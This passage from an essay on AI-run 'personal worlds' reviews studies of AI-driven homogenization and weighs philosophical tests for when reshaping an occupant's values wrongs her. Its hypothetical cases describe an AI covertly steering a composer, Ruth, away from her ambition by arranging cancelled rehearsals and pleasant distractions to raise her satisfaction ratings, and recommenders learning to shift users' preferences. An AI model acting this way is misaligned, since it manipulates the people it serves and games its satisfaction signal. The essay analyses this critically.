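Recommendations leave the final choice to the user. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, examined what happens when an AI agent chooses instead. They asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, one of 150 films, one of 150 books and one of 150 podcasts. A generic agent then made the same number of choices with no information about the person. A personalized agent chose using a 20-line description of the person, which another model had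 written from their ChatGPT history.

The table shows how the agents' choices differed from people's own, in standard deviations.

| | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of less popular items | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across topics | +0.29 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Difference between the items chosen | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose a varied set of popular items. It had no information about the people it was choosing for, so it had no basis for giving them different sets. The personalized agent chose items that were more unusual but more similar to one another.

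Matz and colleagues call the first row distinctiveness, but it only measures how obscure the items were. An agent that chose the same little-known film for everybody would score well on it while making their selections identical.

In a separate study of 1,000 Facebook users, a generic agent and a personalized agent chose between pairs of pages that each user already followed. The pattern was similar, but here personalization only weakened the preference for popular pages, which both agents showed. The personalized agent also reduced the spread of topics more than the generic agent did.

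Having the agent choose items one at a time instead of as a set made the losses in the catalogue study worse. So did giving it the person's past choices of the same kind, such as films they had picked, instead of a general description. A personal world would probably do both, because it would have to keep choosing what happened next and would have a detailed record of how its occupant had responded to similar events.

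When agents used a general description, people who had chosen a wide range of items were no more likely than others to get a wide range from their agent. Agents that used past choices were better at matching how much variety each person liked, especially when they chose a whole set at once, but they also narrowed the range more.

When people chose for themselves, the order of the catalogue made almost no difference to how varied their choices were, even when ChatGPT had personalised that order. But they could still see all 150 items, whereas the occupant of a personal world could not browse the neighbours, jobs and arguments that the AI had left out.

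Matz and colleagues measured what agents chose, but not whether anyone's tastes changed after living with those choices. Their results are good evidence of what a personalized AI would offer an occupant, which is only the first step towards changing what the occupant wants.

### One model, many writers

Language models can also make people's work more alike by giving them similar ideas. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote short stories with or without access to plot ideas from GPT-4. Stories written without AI had an average similarity of 90.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this by 0.9 points, and access to five raised it by 0.7. Readers still judged the stories by writers with access to AI ideas to be more creative.

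Every idea in Doshi and Hauser's experiment came from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the experiment with ideas from ten invented personas that differed in culture, interests and ways of thinking. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots generated with the original prompt. People who used the varied ideas wrote stories that were no more alike than stories by people who had no AI. The experiment included only 97 stories, so it could have missed a small increase in similarity, but an increase as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found is unlikely.

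Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, gave writers either one AI assistant or two with different roles. In argumentative essays, for example, one of the two raised counterarguments and the other focused on logic and evidence. Among the 247 people analyzed, the ideas in their essays had an average similarity of 0.735 (out of 1) without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

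The difference between having one assistant and having two was not quite statistically significant. The two assistants also ran on different companies' models as well as playing different roles, which combined two changes in one comparison. Some writers found two assistants overwhelming, and people rated a single assistant as more helpful. A system that adapted to those ratings might drop the second assistant and lose whatever variety it had preserved.

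How alike people's writing becomes also depends on how they use an AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of those 55 hardly used it to generate text, and their essays were about as varied as those written without AI. The heavy users' essays clustered tightly, and 68.9% more of them took a neutral position than in the group without AI. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so some of this difference may reflect the kind of person who lets an AI write an essay.

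The heavy users thought their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with their work as people who had written without AI were with theirs. A system that relied on satisfaction would therefore have missed a loss that the writers had noticed.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three companies' models edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. Students who revised their own essays made small changes in many directions. All three models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, sometimes even when instructed to correct only the grammar. Choosing a different company's AI may therefore do little to keep a person's writing distinctive.

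*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports a similar trend outside experiments, with writing styles becoming more uniform on Reddit and in academic papers, and less clearly in news articles. Writers' personal traits were also harder to infer from AI-assisted text. Because these are observations over time, factors other than AI may have contributed. People can also adopt a blander writing style without becoming blander themselves.

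### Opinions and values

Evidence that chatbots make people's opinions more alike is weaker. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 conversations with language models changed people's views on many topics but left the gap between political parties about the same size. Earlier deliberative polls, in which groups of citizens discussed similar questions with each other, had narrowed that gap.

One reason may be that chatbots accommodate the people they talk to. In an experiment reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people and a chatbot discussed a subject on which they disagreed. The people's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position changed more. An AI that adopts each user's opinion won't make its users agree with one another.

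Only Rahman and colleagues' dilemma experiment measured values themselves. All three of its chatbots shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, but people did not rank their values more similarly as a result, and the advice they wrote did not become detectably more alike either.

After the next dilemma, which involved no AI, the chatbot users' answers were less spread out than the readers' by about 27% of the original spread. The researchers traced this to how sharply people distinguished between values. Someone who rates achievement at 6 and tradition at 1 distinguishes more sharply than someone who rates them at 4 and 3, though both put achievement first. The chatbot users had become more alike in how sharply they distinguished between values, with no detectable convergence on which values came first. With 200 people and one short conversation each, the experiment could have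 missed a moderate convergence, and it could not show the effect of years of pushing in a common direction.

### How people who never meet can converge

Qiu and colleagues' paper on lock-in describes how an AI could gradually make a population think alike. In their Bayesian model, people never speak to each other, only to an AI that passes on a summary of everyone's beliefs. The condition given earlier for settling on a falsehood has its threshold at (N − 1)ab = 1. In simulations with this expression at 0.9, the group approached the truth, but at 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

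Separating people therefore doesn't stop their beliefs from converging if they all talk to an AI that learns from all of them. If each person had an AI that learned only from them, people might still become locked into their beliefs, but there would be no reason for those beliefs to be the same.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 language-model agents standing in for people. Each agent held an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. An AI authority read all the opinions and sent back a summary, and the agents revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. Opinions became much less varied on all four subjects, gathering near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 rather than in the middle. Unlike these agents, real people would also learn from events, and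 they might not trust an authority just because somebody told them to.

To study real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. Entropy treats every pair of categories as equally different, so they arranged the concepts in a tree, where Catholicism is closer to Protestantism than to taxation, and measured how far apart people's concepts were.

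Over the year, the variety of value-related concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Qiu and colleagues take this as early evidence of a feedback loop, because the newer versions had been trained on more recent human data.

Those figures pool everyone's messages, so they can't separate the two kinds of variety. An analysis that followed the same heaviest users over time comes closer to measuring within-person variety. All six of its measures fell after the updates, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers' preferred measure was not one of them. People may also have brought different tasks to the new versions, and someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may still practice it as much as before.

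### Would separate worlds converge?

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modeled how much personalization is enough to keep people different. Each writer has a preferred style and adapts partly to an AI, with a conformity strength λ between 0 and 1. The AI's updates draw partly on that writer's own text, in proportion ρ, and partly on everyone's. If two writers' preferred styles differ by d, their actual styles end up differing by

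d(1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ)

When λ is 0.8, the writers keep 20% of their original difference if ρ is 0, 33% if ρ is 0.5, 71% if ρ is 0.9 and all of it if ρ is 1. So an AI that takes only a tenth of its updates from the population (ρ = 0.9) still removes more than a quarter of the difference. In the paper's simulations, which used other settings, variety between writers tripled from 0.057 to 0.171 as ρ rose from 0 to 1.

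This is encouraging for personal worlds, but the model assumes that each writer's preferred style never changes. It shows how people might stop acting on their differences, but it can't address the worry that personal worlds would change the preferences themselves. In the closed world modeled earlier, nothing pulled occupants back toward their starting values, so even a slight pull shared by all the AIs eventually brought them to the same values.

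If the same model ran every world and tried to raise the same satisfaction signal, it might make people more alike by encouraging wants that are easy to satisfy in almost everyone, such as the want for praise. In a 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender drove users' preferences to one spot, but the researchers had made the same regions of preference space rewarding for every user. If one person is easiest to please with praise and another with solitude, the same objective would push their preferences in different directions.

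Whether occupants become more alike could also depend on how far ahead their AIs plan. In a made-up case, an AI can either move a mountaineer towards harder climbs, which loses 30 points at first and then gains 3 a day, or teach her to live for praise, which loses 1,000 points at first and then gains 5 a day. After a year, the harder climbs have gained 1,065 points in total and praise has gained 825, but praise overtakes the climbs after 485 days. If the AI of someone who loves church music faces similar numbers, AIs that plan one year ahead will keep the two occupants different, while AIs that plan for decades will make them alike by teaching both to live for praise.

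Isolation could also make people more different, because it removes social pressure to conform. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, such pressure pulled people towards a middle position that suited none of them. Thejaswi and colleagues treat conformity partly as a response to reward, since readers and reviewers may favour standard prose. A poet whose only readers were in her own world would have no outside critics to please.

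She might still have critics, because the AI could fill her world with characters who approved of some poems and not others. If she were isolated from other humans, the pressure on her would then come from one source instead of many. If the characters in every world came from the same model, they might have similar manners and ideas of a good poem, much as the three companies' models edited essays in a common direction. Isolation would also remove people who increase variety, such as the friend who drags her to a wrestling match.

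Social pressure therefore seems a weaker reason to expect lasting variety than it first appears. Separate worlds would probably keep people different if each AI learned only from its own occupant and if the wants that are easiest to satisfy varied from person to person. A shared model and satisfaction signal would work against that variety, and building a separate model from scratch for every occupant would be very expensive.

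One cause of convergence should weaken, though, if an AI can generate content on demand. A feed can only recommend what somebody has made, and few people make things for rare tastes. Someone who wants comic operas about beekeeping will soon run out and have to watch something more popular, whereas an AI could keep writing new ones.

But the AI would have to be able to write a good beekeeping opera. Wan and Kalman's least distinctive persona was a North American with an interest in business, and they suggest that this background may be close to patterns common in the model's training data. A model may be similarly weak at tastes that appear rarely in that data, and write beekeeping operas that are much like its other operas apart from the subject. People with rare tastes would then be limited by a shortage of examples in the training data instead of a shortage of works in the catalogue. Varied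 prompts helped in the story experiment, so an AI that knew its occupant well might overcome some of this.

### What people consume and what they value

Most of these studies count podcasts, films, words or ideas, but people can choose the same thing for different reasons. A devout woman might listen to a sermon every morning, while her neighbour listens to it because he is writing a book against the preacher. A recommender would record them as identical. Conversely, two people who care equally about justice might have no category in common, because one spends the evenings on courtroom dramas and the other on labour history.

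The variety in what one person consumes can be misleading in the same way. A doctor who gives up novels, football and the news to work on a cure for her son's illness consumes a much narrower range of things than before, perhaps because of a value she has always held. Someone else may sample every genre on Spotify without caring deeply about any of them.

Consumption shows what people encounter, and people rarely come to value something they have never encountered. Spotify's listeners and Matz and colleagues' agents made narrower choices, which is a reason to look for changes in values but doesn't measure them. The years-long randomized trial described earlier could test for these changes directly if it included both a generic and a personalized AI. Researchers could then calculate how much each person's priorities varied from one occasion to the next, and how much people differed from one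 another.

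## When does a change of values wrong the occupant, and when is it growth?

A change of values most clearly wrongs the occupant when the AI causes the change in order to raise a score, and she would reject it if she learned how it happened. It looks most like growth when she was working towards it herself. Many changes fall in between. Philosophers have proposed several ways to judge them, but most rely on something that the AI in a personal world could alter.

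Suppose Ruth enters her world at thirty wanting to compose difficult music, the kind that players must rehearse for weeks and few listeners enjoy the first time. Five years later she has stopped composing. She spends her evenings listening to gentle piano tunes, and she is content.

In one version of this story, the AI steers Ruth. It notices that her ratings fall after a day at her desk and rise after an evening of tunes, so it gives her neighbours who love tunes and a string quartet that keeps cancelling rehearsals. It also arranges pleasant invitations for the hours when she used to work. It never lies to her or forbids her to compose.

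In another version, Ruth learns by trying. The AI finds her a good teacher and an orchestra that plays whatever she writes. She finishes two symphonies, hears them played well, and realizes that she doesn't enjoy composing and mainly wanted people to admire her for it. In both versions she starts with the same preferences at thirty and ends with the same ones at thirty-five, so we can't tell the versions apart by looking only at those preferences.

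### Asking Ruth now or asking her then

The simplest test is whether Ruth's life satisfies the preferences she has now. It does, so by this test the AI has not wronged her, even if it steered her. A merit of this test is that nobody else can overrule Ruth about her own life.

However, an AI can pass this test by changing the person. The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that would give a man new desires. By assumption, he would then do better on every general measure of subjective well-being, including how far he gets what he wants. His beliefs about his life would be accurate, unlike those of someone in Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies pleasant illusions. Anyone who would still refuse the pill must think that later satisfaction doesn't fully make up for losing what one cares about now.

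The test also gives no guidance if people can adapt to anything. Elster points out in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that if people's preferences adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them. If an AI could make Ruth equally happy with symphonies, piano tunes or silence, the test would give it no reason to prefer one to another.

The test could instead give Ruth a veto at thirty, when she entered, so that the AI wrongs her if it brings about a change she would have rejected then. She would have been appalled by the piano tunes, so by this test the AI wronged her if it steered her toward them. A veto also protects people who expect their resolve to weaken, as Alice did when she asked for help with her diet.

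But if Ruth learned by trying, the veto would hold her to a mistake. It would also give special authority to the values she held at whatever age she entered. If she had entered at twelve, for example, she might have vetoed composing because she preferred ponies.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) raises a similar difficulty with the example of a young man who wants above all to be a poet. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. People who want to swim this evening, for example, usually want to only if they still feel like it then. But the young man wants to be a poet later in life whether or not he still wants it then. If desires count equally whenever a person has them, he may have a strong reason in middle age to write poems he no longer wants to write, which most people would find hard to accept.

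### Changes that are hard to approve in advance

Ruth's veto at thirty may also rest on ignorance that more thinking could not have removed. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. People can't know beforehand how much such an experience will be worth to them, because they have never had anything like it. Their present preferences are also a doubtful guide, since the experience may replace them.

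Paul suggests that people can still choose such an experience because they want to discover what it is like and who they will become. That reply applies to decisions people know they are making. If the AI steered Ruth, it never gave her that choice. She accepted a few hundred invitations, none of which looked like a decision to give up music.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard considers people who set out to acquire a value they don't yet have, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student can't fully see what is good about the music, or she wouldn't need the class, but she sees enough to think that her present taste falls short. Wanting to love the music isn't enough, because people can't normally acquire a desire just by deciding to have it, as Elijah Millgram argues in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998). So she has to practise, get things wrong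 and keep going while the music still bores her. An AI that froze her tastes on the first day of class would stop her from becoming the person she was trying to become.

Callard's account explains much of what is troubling about the version in which the AI steered Ruth. She did not work to become content with piano tunes, and she didn't know that the AI was leading her there. At thirty, she may well have been an aspirant in Callard's sense, having worked for years to learn to enjoy difficult music.

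Aspiration can't be the whole test, though. People also change through grief or by falling in love, and many are glad of changes they never worked towards. An AI could also prompt the aspiration itself. If it had every friend in Ruth's world tell her that she was too hard on herself, she might decide to become more easy-going and work for years towards a goal the AI had chosen.

### Weighing the earlier self against the later one

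Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Ruth's case is normatively ambiguous because no life is best by her standards at both ages. One response is the compromise Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), in which people take a weighted average of the scores their past, present and future selves give each option.

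Suppose Ruth at thirty rates a life of composing at 10 and a life of ease at 2, but at thirty-five rates them at 3 and 8. If her later ratings get weight w and her earlier ones get 1 − w, the weighted average is 10 − 7w for composing and 2 + 6w for ease.

| Weight on the later self | Composing | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |

The two lives tie when w is 8/13, or about 0.62. The arithmetic doesn't show whether w should be above or below that value. The sum also assumes that a 10 means the same to Ruth at both ages, which was already doubtful in Bob's case.

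A more serious difficulty is that the AI helps to decide which later self does the scoring. The earlier Ruth prefers composing by 8 points, so at equal weights ease wins only if the later Ruth prefers it by more than 8. She prefers it by 5, so composing wins. But if the AI kept changing her preferences until she scored ease at 10 and composing at 1, ease would win by 6 to 5.5. Counting the earlier self's scores might therefore lead the AI to change Ruth more thoroughly than it would have if it had only needed her to end up content.

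A low enough weight on the later self would prevent this. On a scale from 0 to 10, nobody can prefer ease by more than 10 points, so if the later Ruth's weight were below 8/18, or about 0.44, she could never outweigh the earlier one. In this case, that would in effect restore the veto, and it would restrict Ruth just as much if she had learned by trying.

The table leaves out part of Pettigrew's proposal, which is that each possible life should be scored by the selves who would live it. In the table, the Ruth who listens to piano tunes scores both lives. If a quartet had turned up and Ruth had kept composing, she might score that life at 9 by the age of thirty-five. Composing would then win by 9.5 to 5 at equal weights, and by 9.2 to 6.8 even with a weight of 0.8 on the later self. If she had tried composing and found she disliked it, her score for continuing might really be 3, and the numbers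 would be the same as in the table.

This version distinguishes the two stories if somebody knows how Ruth would have felt had she kept composing. In a personal world, how she would have felt also depends on the AI. If the quartet would have kept cancelling as long as she kept composing, it may be true that she would have been miserable.

### How the preference came about

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. *Sour Grapes* uses the fable to question utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. If welfare is getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't reduce his welfare, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

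Elster calls the fox's preference adaptive. An adaptive preference forms when a person's wants adjust to the available options "behind his back", without the person intending it. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, explains this adjustment as an unconscious response to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as a Buddhist might.

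Elster's account also suggests ways to check whether a preference is adaptive. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option comes back, whereas the results of learning tend to last. They also tend to involve disparaging what one can't have, while character planning involves finding more to like in what one can have. Somebody could give Ruth a reliable quartet and free time and see whether she went back to her desk. If she now calls difficult music pretentious noise, that is a sign of an adaptive preference, although people who have learned from experience sometimes talk that way too.

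By this test, Ruth's preference is not adaptive if she learned by trying, because she could compose as much as she liked. But if the AI steered her and the cancelled rehearsals made composing seem hopeless, she is in much the same position as the fox.

But the AI could have left the quartet alone and steered her just by making the invitations and piano tunes more and more delightful. She could still have composed throughout, so she would have had nothing to adapt to.

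A test of origins can also disqualify too many preferences. Ruth's love of difficult music may have begun with a teacher whose approval she badly wanted, and she may never have noticed the connection. If an unnoticed cause is enough to discredit a preference, then her ambition at thirty is as suspect as her contentment at thirty-five.

### What she is still able to do

Some philosophers assess a person's situation by what they can actually do and be, whatever they have come to want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. She earned less than the men and had no prospect of promotion. She accepted this as the way things were, but her acceptance didn't make it fair. Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health, friendship with others and the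 ability to plan one's own life.

Nussbaum's list covers Ruth's case directly, because it includes being able to produce musical works of one's own choice. Nussbaum asks that people have this ability but leaves them free not to use it, just as a person who fasts, unlike one who has no food, could still eat. Ruth may therefore listen to piano tunes for the rest of her life, as long as she could still compose if she wanted to. If the quartet would never turn up, she lacks that ability even though she doesn't miss it.

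The AI can't pass this test by changing Ruth's mind, which is a great advantage in a personal world. But somebody has to write the list, and people with different values will disagree about what belongs on it. If the developers wrote a detailed list into every world, it would pull everyone the same way, as the fixed values did in Tomašev and colleagues' model. Nussbaum keeps her list general and open to revision, partly to leave room for different ways of life.

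However, a general list is little help in judging a change from one decent life to another. An AI that kept a piano, manuscript paper and a willing quartet in Ruth's world would satisfy the list, even if it worked hard to keep her from wanting them.

### What she would endorse on reflection

Donald Bruckner thinks philosophers have condemned too many adaptive preferences. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates them from the bad ones. For example, a runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adjusted his wants to his options, but nobody would call his love of swimming a mistake, and he would probably stand by it if he thought about it carefully.

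Richard Brandt, in a chapter of Fehige and Wessels's collection, describes more exactly what such reflection might involve. He counts a preference as open to rational criticism if vividly picturing well-confirmed facts would change it. A preference may fail this test because it depends on a passing mood, suggestions from teachers, false beliefs or a generalization from unusual cases, or because the person has overlooked something unpleasant about its object.

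If the AI steered Ruth, she may have made that last mistake, since most string quartets don't cancel every rehearsal. Suppose she reads a full record of what the AI did and why. She may be furious and go back to her desk. She would then be rejecting the change, and would have good grounds to say the AI wronged her. If she had instead learned by trying, little in the record would surprise her and she would probably shrug.

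She might also learn that the AI had steered her and be glad it did. By Bruckner's test, her contentment then seems rational. But five years of comfort may have changed how she reflects as well as what she wants. Someone who has learned to avoid anything unpleasant may not think for long about a lost ambition, and the friends she talks it over with are characters run by the same AI.

Time away from the AI could help undo shallow changes, such as the brief shift that Rahman and colleagues found. There is no comparable evidence on whether the effects of five years in a personal world could be undone, or how long that would take.

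Somebody also has to choose the standards for reflection. Fehige's encyclopedia entry *Preferences* (2006) describes the objection that preferences caused by brainwashing or false information shouldn't count. If the objection is right, he explains, it is incoherent to claim that all reason and value come from people's preferences, because we need some further standard to decide which preferences count. The designers of a personal world would face the same problem. Before they could tell the AI to follow Ruth's preferences, they would have to decide how long she should reflect, what she should know and whom she should talk to.

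### Wants made in order to be satisfied

An AI could also leave Ruth's old wants alone and give her new ones that are easier to satisfy. Fehige and Wessels observe that some actions determine which preferences will exist, and that debate about such actions has mostly concerned matters of life and death, such as contraception and population policy. In a personal world, the AI could create preferences every day.

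The philosopher Christoph Fehige argues that a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied preference is in itself no better than no preference at all. He calls this view antifrustrationism. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

Suppose Ruth still has a desire of strength 10 to compose, and the AI can either help her do it or distract her with twenty new desires of strength 2, all of which it satisfies. An ordinary count adds points for satisfied desires and subtracts points for frustrated ones, while Fehige's count only subtracts points for frustrated ones.

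| What the AI does | Ordinary count | Fehige's count |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her compose | 10 | 0 |
| Adds twenty satisfied wants, and she never composes | 40 − 10 = 30 | −10 |

On the ordinary count, the AI should keep inventing pleasures for Ruth because each one makes her frustrated ambition matter less, but on Fehige's count, no number of new pleasures can make up for that frustration.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines offering to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake every morning with a strong desire for it, and he would make sure that you always had enough. Simply adding up satisfied desires gives the odd result that the addiction greatly improves your life, because it adds thousands of them. Parfit suggests counting only global desires, which concern one's whole life or a large part of it, and few people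 would choose the addicted life as a whole. But Ruth's global desires have changed too, so we still have to decide whether to use her desires from before or after the change.

Fehige's view is also awkward for personal worlds, because an AI could reach the best possible score, zero, by ridding Ruth of every want that was hard to satisfy. Once she no longer wanted to compose, she would have no ambition left to frustrate. The view would give the same score to any world that talked its occupants out of wanting anything difficult.

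One way to block this is to keep counting Ruth's old desire. At thirty, she wanted to be composing at thirty-five whether or not she still felt like it, so her life of ease frustrates that desire and scores −10. But the young man's desire to be a poet would then count too. So we can use Fehige's view to settle what is wrong with manufacturing wants only if we have already decided how much past desires matter.

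The view also seems to undervalue discovery. If a child who has never wanted anything to do with music hears a cello and falls in love with it, the new love adds nothing good on Fehige's view, however often she gets to play. Someone who accepted the view could still allow an AI to cultivate new tastes on request, as with the woman who wanted to understand opera, because that fulfils an existing wish. Tastes that nobody asked for would need some other justification, such as helping to satisfy wants the person already had.

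### When the measure becomes the value

An AI might also change Ruth's values just by showing her a number. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple whose step counts came to determine what they did on a long European holiday. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners with friends when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen suspects they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

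By Nguyen's definition, value capture happens when three things are true:

- a person has rich or subtle values, or is still working them out;
- their surroundings present a simplified version of a value, often as a number;
- that version, unchanged, comes to dominate their reasoning about that part of life.

Using a number as a rough guide doesn't count, as long as the person steps back now and then to ask whether it still serves what they care about.

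Suppose Ruth's world shows her a score out of 100 for how much each audience enjoyed her music. Her quartets get about 30 and her piano tunes get 90, so she starts writing tunes. She may still sincerely say that she cares about difficult music. Nguyen calls this application capture, in which a person's stated value stays the same but they use the score to judge whether they are living up to it. A yearly questionnaire about Ruth's values would show no change.

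Her consent wouldn't remove the problem, even if she had asked to see the scores. Nguyen points out that people often buy step counters because they want the motivation. He doesn't think that value capture is always wrong, and he is undecided about whether it undermines autonomy. His main complaint is that the captured person ends up with an "off the rack" value that fits badly. Institutions need measures that work the same way for everyone, so the measures leave out whatever varies from person to person.

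This complaint may still apply to a personal world, even though such a world needs no common measure and could tailor everything to Ruth. Nguyen thinks that people get well-fitting values by doing the tailoring themselves. Following Millgram, he describes people trying out a goal and noticing whether it leaves them engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to climb harder and harder routes, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant routes he could climb with control, and came home from his trips restored.

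This method depends on feedback that nobody has manipulated. Nguyen could learn from his misery how well the goal suited him because nobody had arranged the rocks to discourage him. If the AI steered Ruth, she may have followed the same method carefully, but using evidence the AI had produced. She tried composing, found her days dull and frustrating, and reasonably concluded from that evidence that it didn't suit her.

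### Judging what the AI did

The AI can influence Ruth's verdict, her evidence and even what would have happened if she had chosen differently, so it makes sense to look at the AI's conduct too. Suppose a husband wants more of his wife's company and secretly gets rid of her manuscripts until she gives up writing. He has wronged her because of what he did and why he did it, even if she ends up happier and never regrets giving up writing.

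Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering can be adapted to personal worlds. The test asks what the AI would have done if cancelled rehearsals had no effect on Ruth's preferences. If it would have left the quartet alone, then it was exploiting its power to change her. Outsiders could in principle apply this test by examining how the AI chose its actions, without asking Ruth whether she is happy.

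A good teacher would fail this test too, because teachers choose exercises partly for their effect on a pupil's tastes. The difference is that the pupil usually knows what the teacher is trying to do, has some say in the aim and can argue about it along the way. An AI that helped Ruth learn to love piano tunes because she had asked it to would be acting like a teacher. (Whether designers can turn such conditions into an objective is a separate problem.)

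If we judge only the AI's conduct, we miss changes that nobody intended. An AI that isn't trying to change Ruth might give her cheerful neighbours because she is lonely, and she might lose her ambition in their company. The AI would have done nothing like hiding her manuscripts, but she might still have lost what mattered most to her, and nobody in her world would have any reason to mention it.

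## Does the case for a world per person survive if worlds reshape their occupants?

The case for personal worlds rests on a short argument:

1. People's values differ, and no single world can satisfy them all.
2. A separate world for each person could satisfy that person's values.
3. Separate worlds would therefore honour the variety of human values better than any shared world could.

The case for a world per person works well for people whose values stay the same. But if a world can change its occupant, "that person's values" in the second step could mean the values she had when she entered or those she has after twenty years inside. The first step is about her values at entry, because those are what people disagree about now. An AI could satisfy everything the occupant later wants without honouring any of the values that made a separate world seem necessary.

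In the voting example, Ann's first choice was a village, Ben's a city and Cleo's a wilderness. Suppose each gets a world, but village life is the easiest kind to make pleasant, and after twenty years the AIs have led Ben and Cleo to prefer it too, so everyone is satisfied. An AI could have reached the same result with fewer resources by putting all three in one village and changing Ben's and Cleo's preferences until they liked it. Yampolskiy proposed separate worlds because merging people's values would probably sacrifice somebody's interests. If changing Ben's and Cleo's preferences in a shared village would sacrifice their interests, then changing them in separate villages would too.

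The argument holds up better if the worlds keep their occupants' preferences and beliefs fixed. Ben keeps his city and his love of cities, and the original differences between people remain. Such worlds suit people who are already sure they are right, but many people value being able to change their minds. A scientist who wants to believe whatever the evidence supports would be badly served by a world that protected her current theories.

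The argument for a world per person was only that it would satisfy the differences people already had. If occupants grow further apart, some of their differences will be new. The two sisters who disagreed mildly about religion could have shared a house when they entered their worlds. Twenty years later they can't, and living in separate worlds is part of the reason they now need them.

Yampolskiy says the target is what an occupant would want after long reflection. That would avoid the ambiguity if an AI could work out what the occupant would want without influencing it. Otherwise, the argument needs some other protection against worlds that change their occupants so that they approve, and the obvious candidate is the freedom to leave.

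### Nozick's framework for utopia

In part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks for a description of one society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, Frank Sinatra and the reader's own parents. He thinks nobody can give one, and proposes instead a framework in which people may set up any kind of community and leave it for any other that will accept them. A community can ban books or share all its income, as long as its members are free to leave.

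Nozick supports this with a thought experiment. Everyone can create a world, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants can stay or leave for worlds they imagine themselves, whose inhabitants can do the same. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. A creator who made himself absolute monarch would soon be alone, because his subjects would be better off in a copy of his world without him. People in different worlds also compete for members by offering them more. Because anyone can leave, each world has to suit the people in it, and no outside authority has to decide how they should live.

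Nozick noticed a loophole that would let a creator imagine people who want above all to live in his world as his slaves, and who would never leave. He therefore forbids creators to describe inhabitants in a way that logically guarantees they will want to stay. A creator could still give them a past that conditions them to want to stay, so Nozick forbids that too, but only when the creator knows what the effect will be. He reasons that a creator who doesn't know about the effect "can't exploit it".

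Machine learning undermines that last step. In the simulated news feed described earlier, the recommender had no access to the rule by which articles made users more partisan, yet it learned to exploit that rule. A system that tries things and repeats whatever scores well can exploit an effect its designers have never noticed.

Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains why the loophole matters so much. Nozick's test treats a stable community as the best one by its members' own standards, which only works if their preferences are held fixed. If the community is changing those preferences, it is also changing the standard used to judge it. Bader adds that stability doesn't show a community is best when people stay because moving is too expensive or because somebody forces them to. A personal world could be misleadingly stable for another reason, because its occupant has stopped wanting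 to leave even though moving is free and nobody uses force.

The framework also gives no reason to regret that Ann, Ben and Cleo converged. As Bader reads Nozick, a range of communities matters only as far as people's preferences differ, and if everyone came to want the same thing, a single uniform community would be best. Anyone who objects to the three villages has to appeal to something else, such as what Ben and Cleo wanted before or how the AIs changed their minds.

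Nozick has another argument for the framework, meant to work even if one way of life is best for everybody. People are too complicated for anyone to design that way of life in advance, so it is better to let them try many communities and abandon the bad ones. Over time, the communities that remain should improve.

This filter fails if communities can change how much their members want to leave. Suppose that 4% of the people in ordinary worlds move each year, out of curiosity or boredom, and that only 1% move out of worlds that have learned to weaken the wish to go. Let three-quarters of all movers choose an ordinary world. If h is the share of people in ordinary worlds, arrivals match departures when

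0.04h = 3 × 0.01(1 − h)

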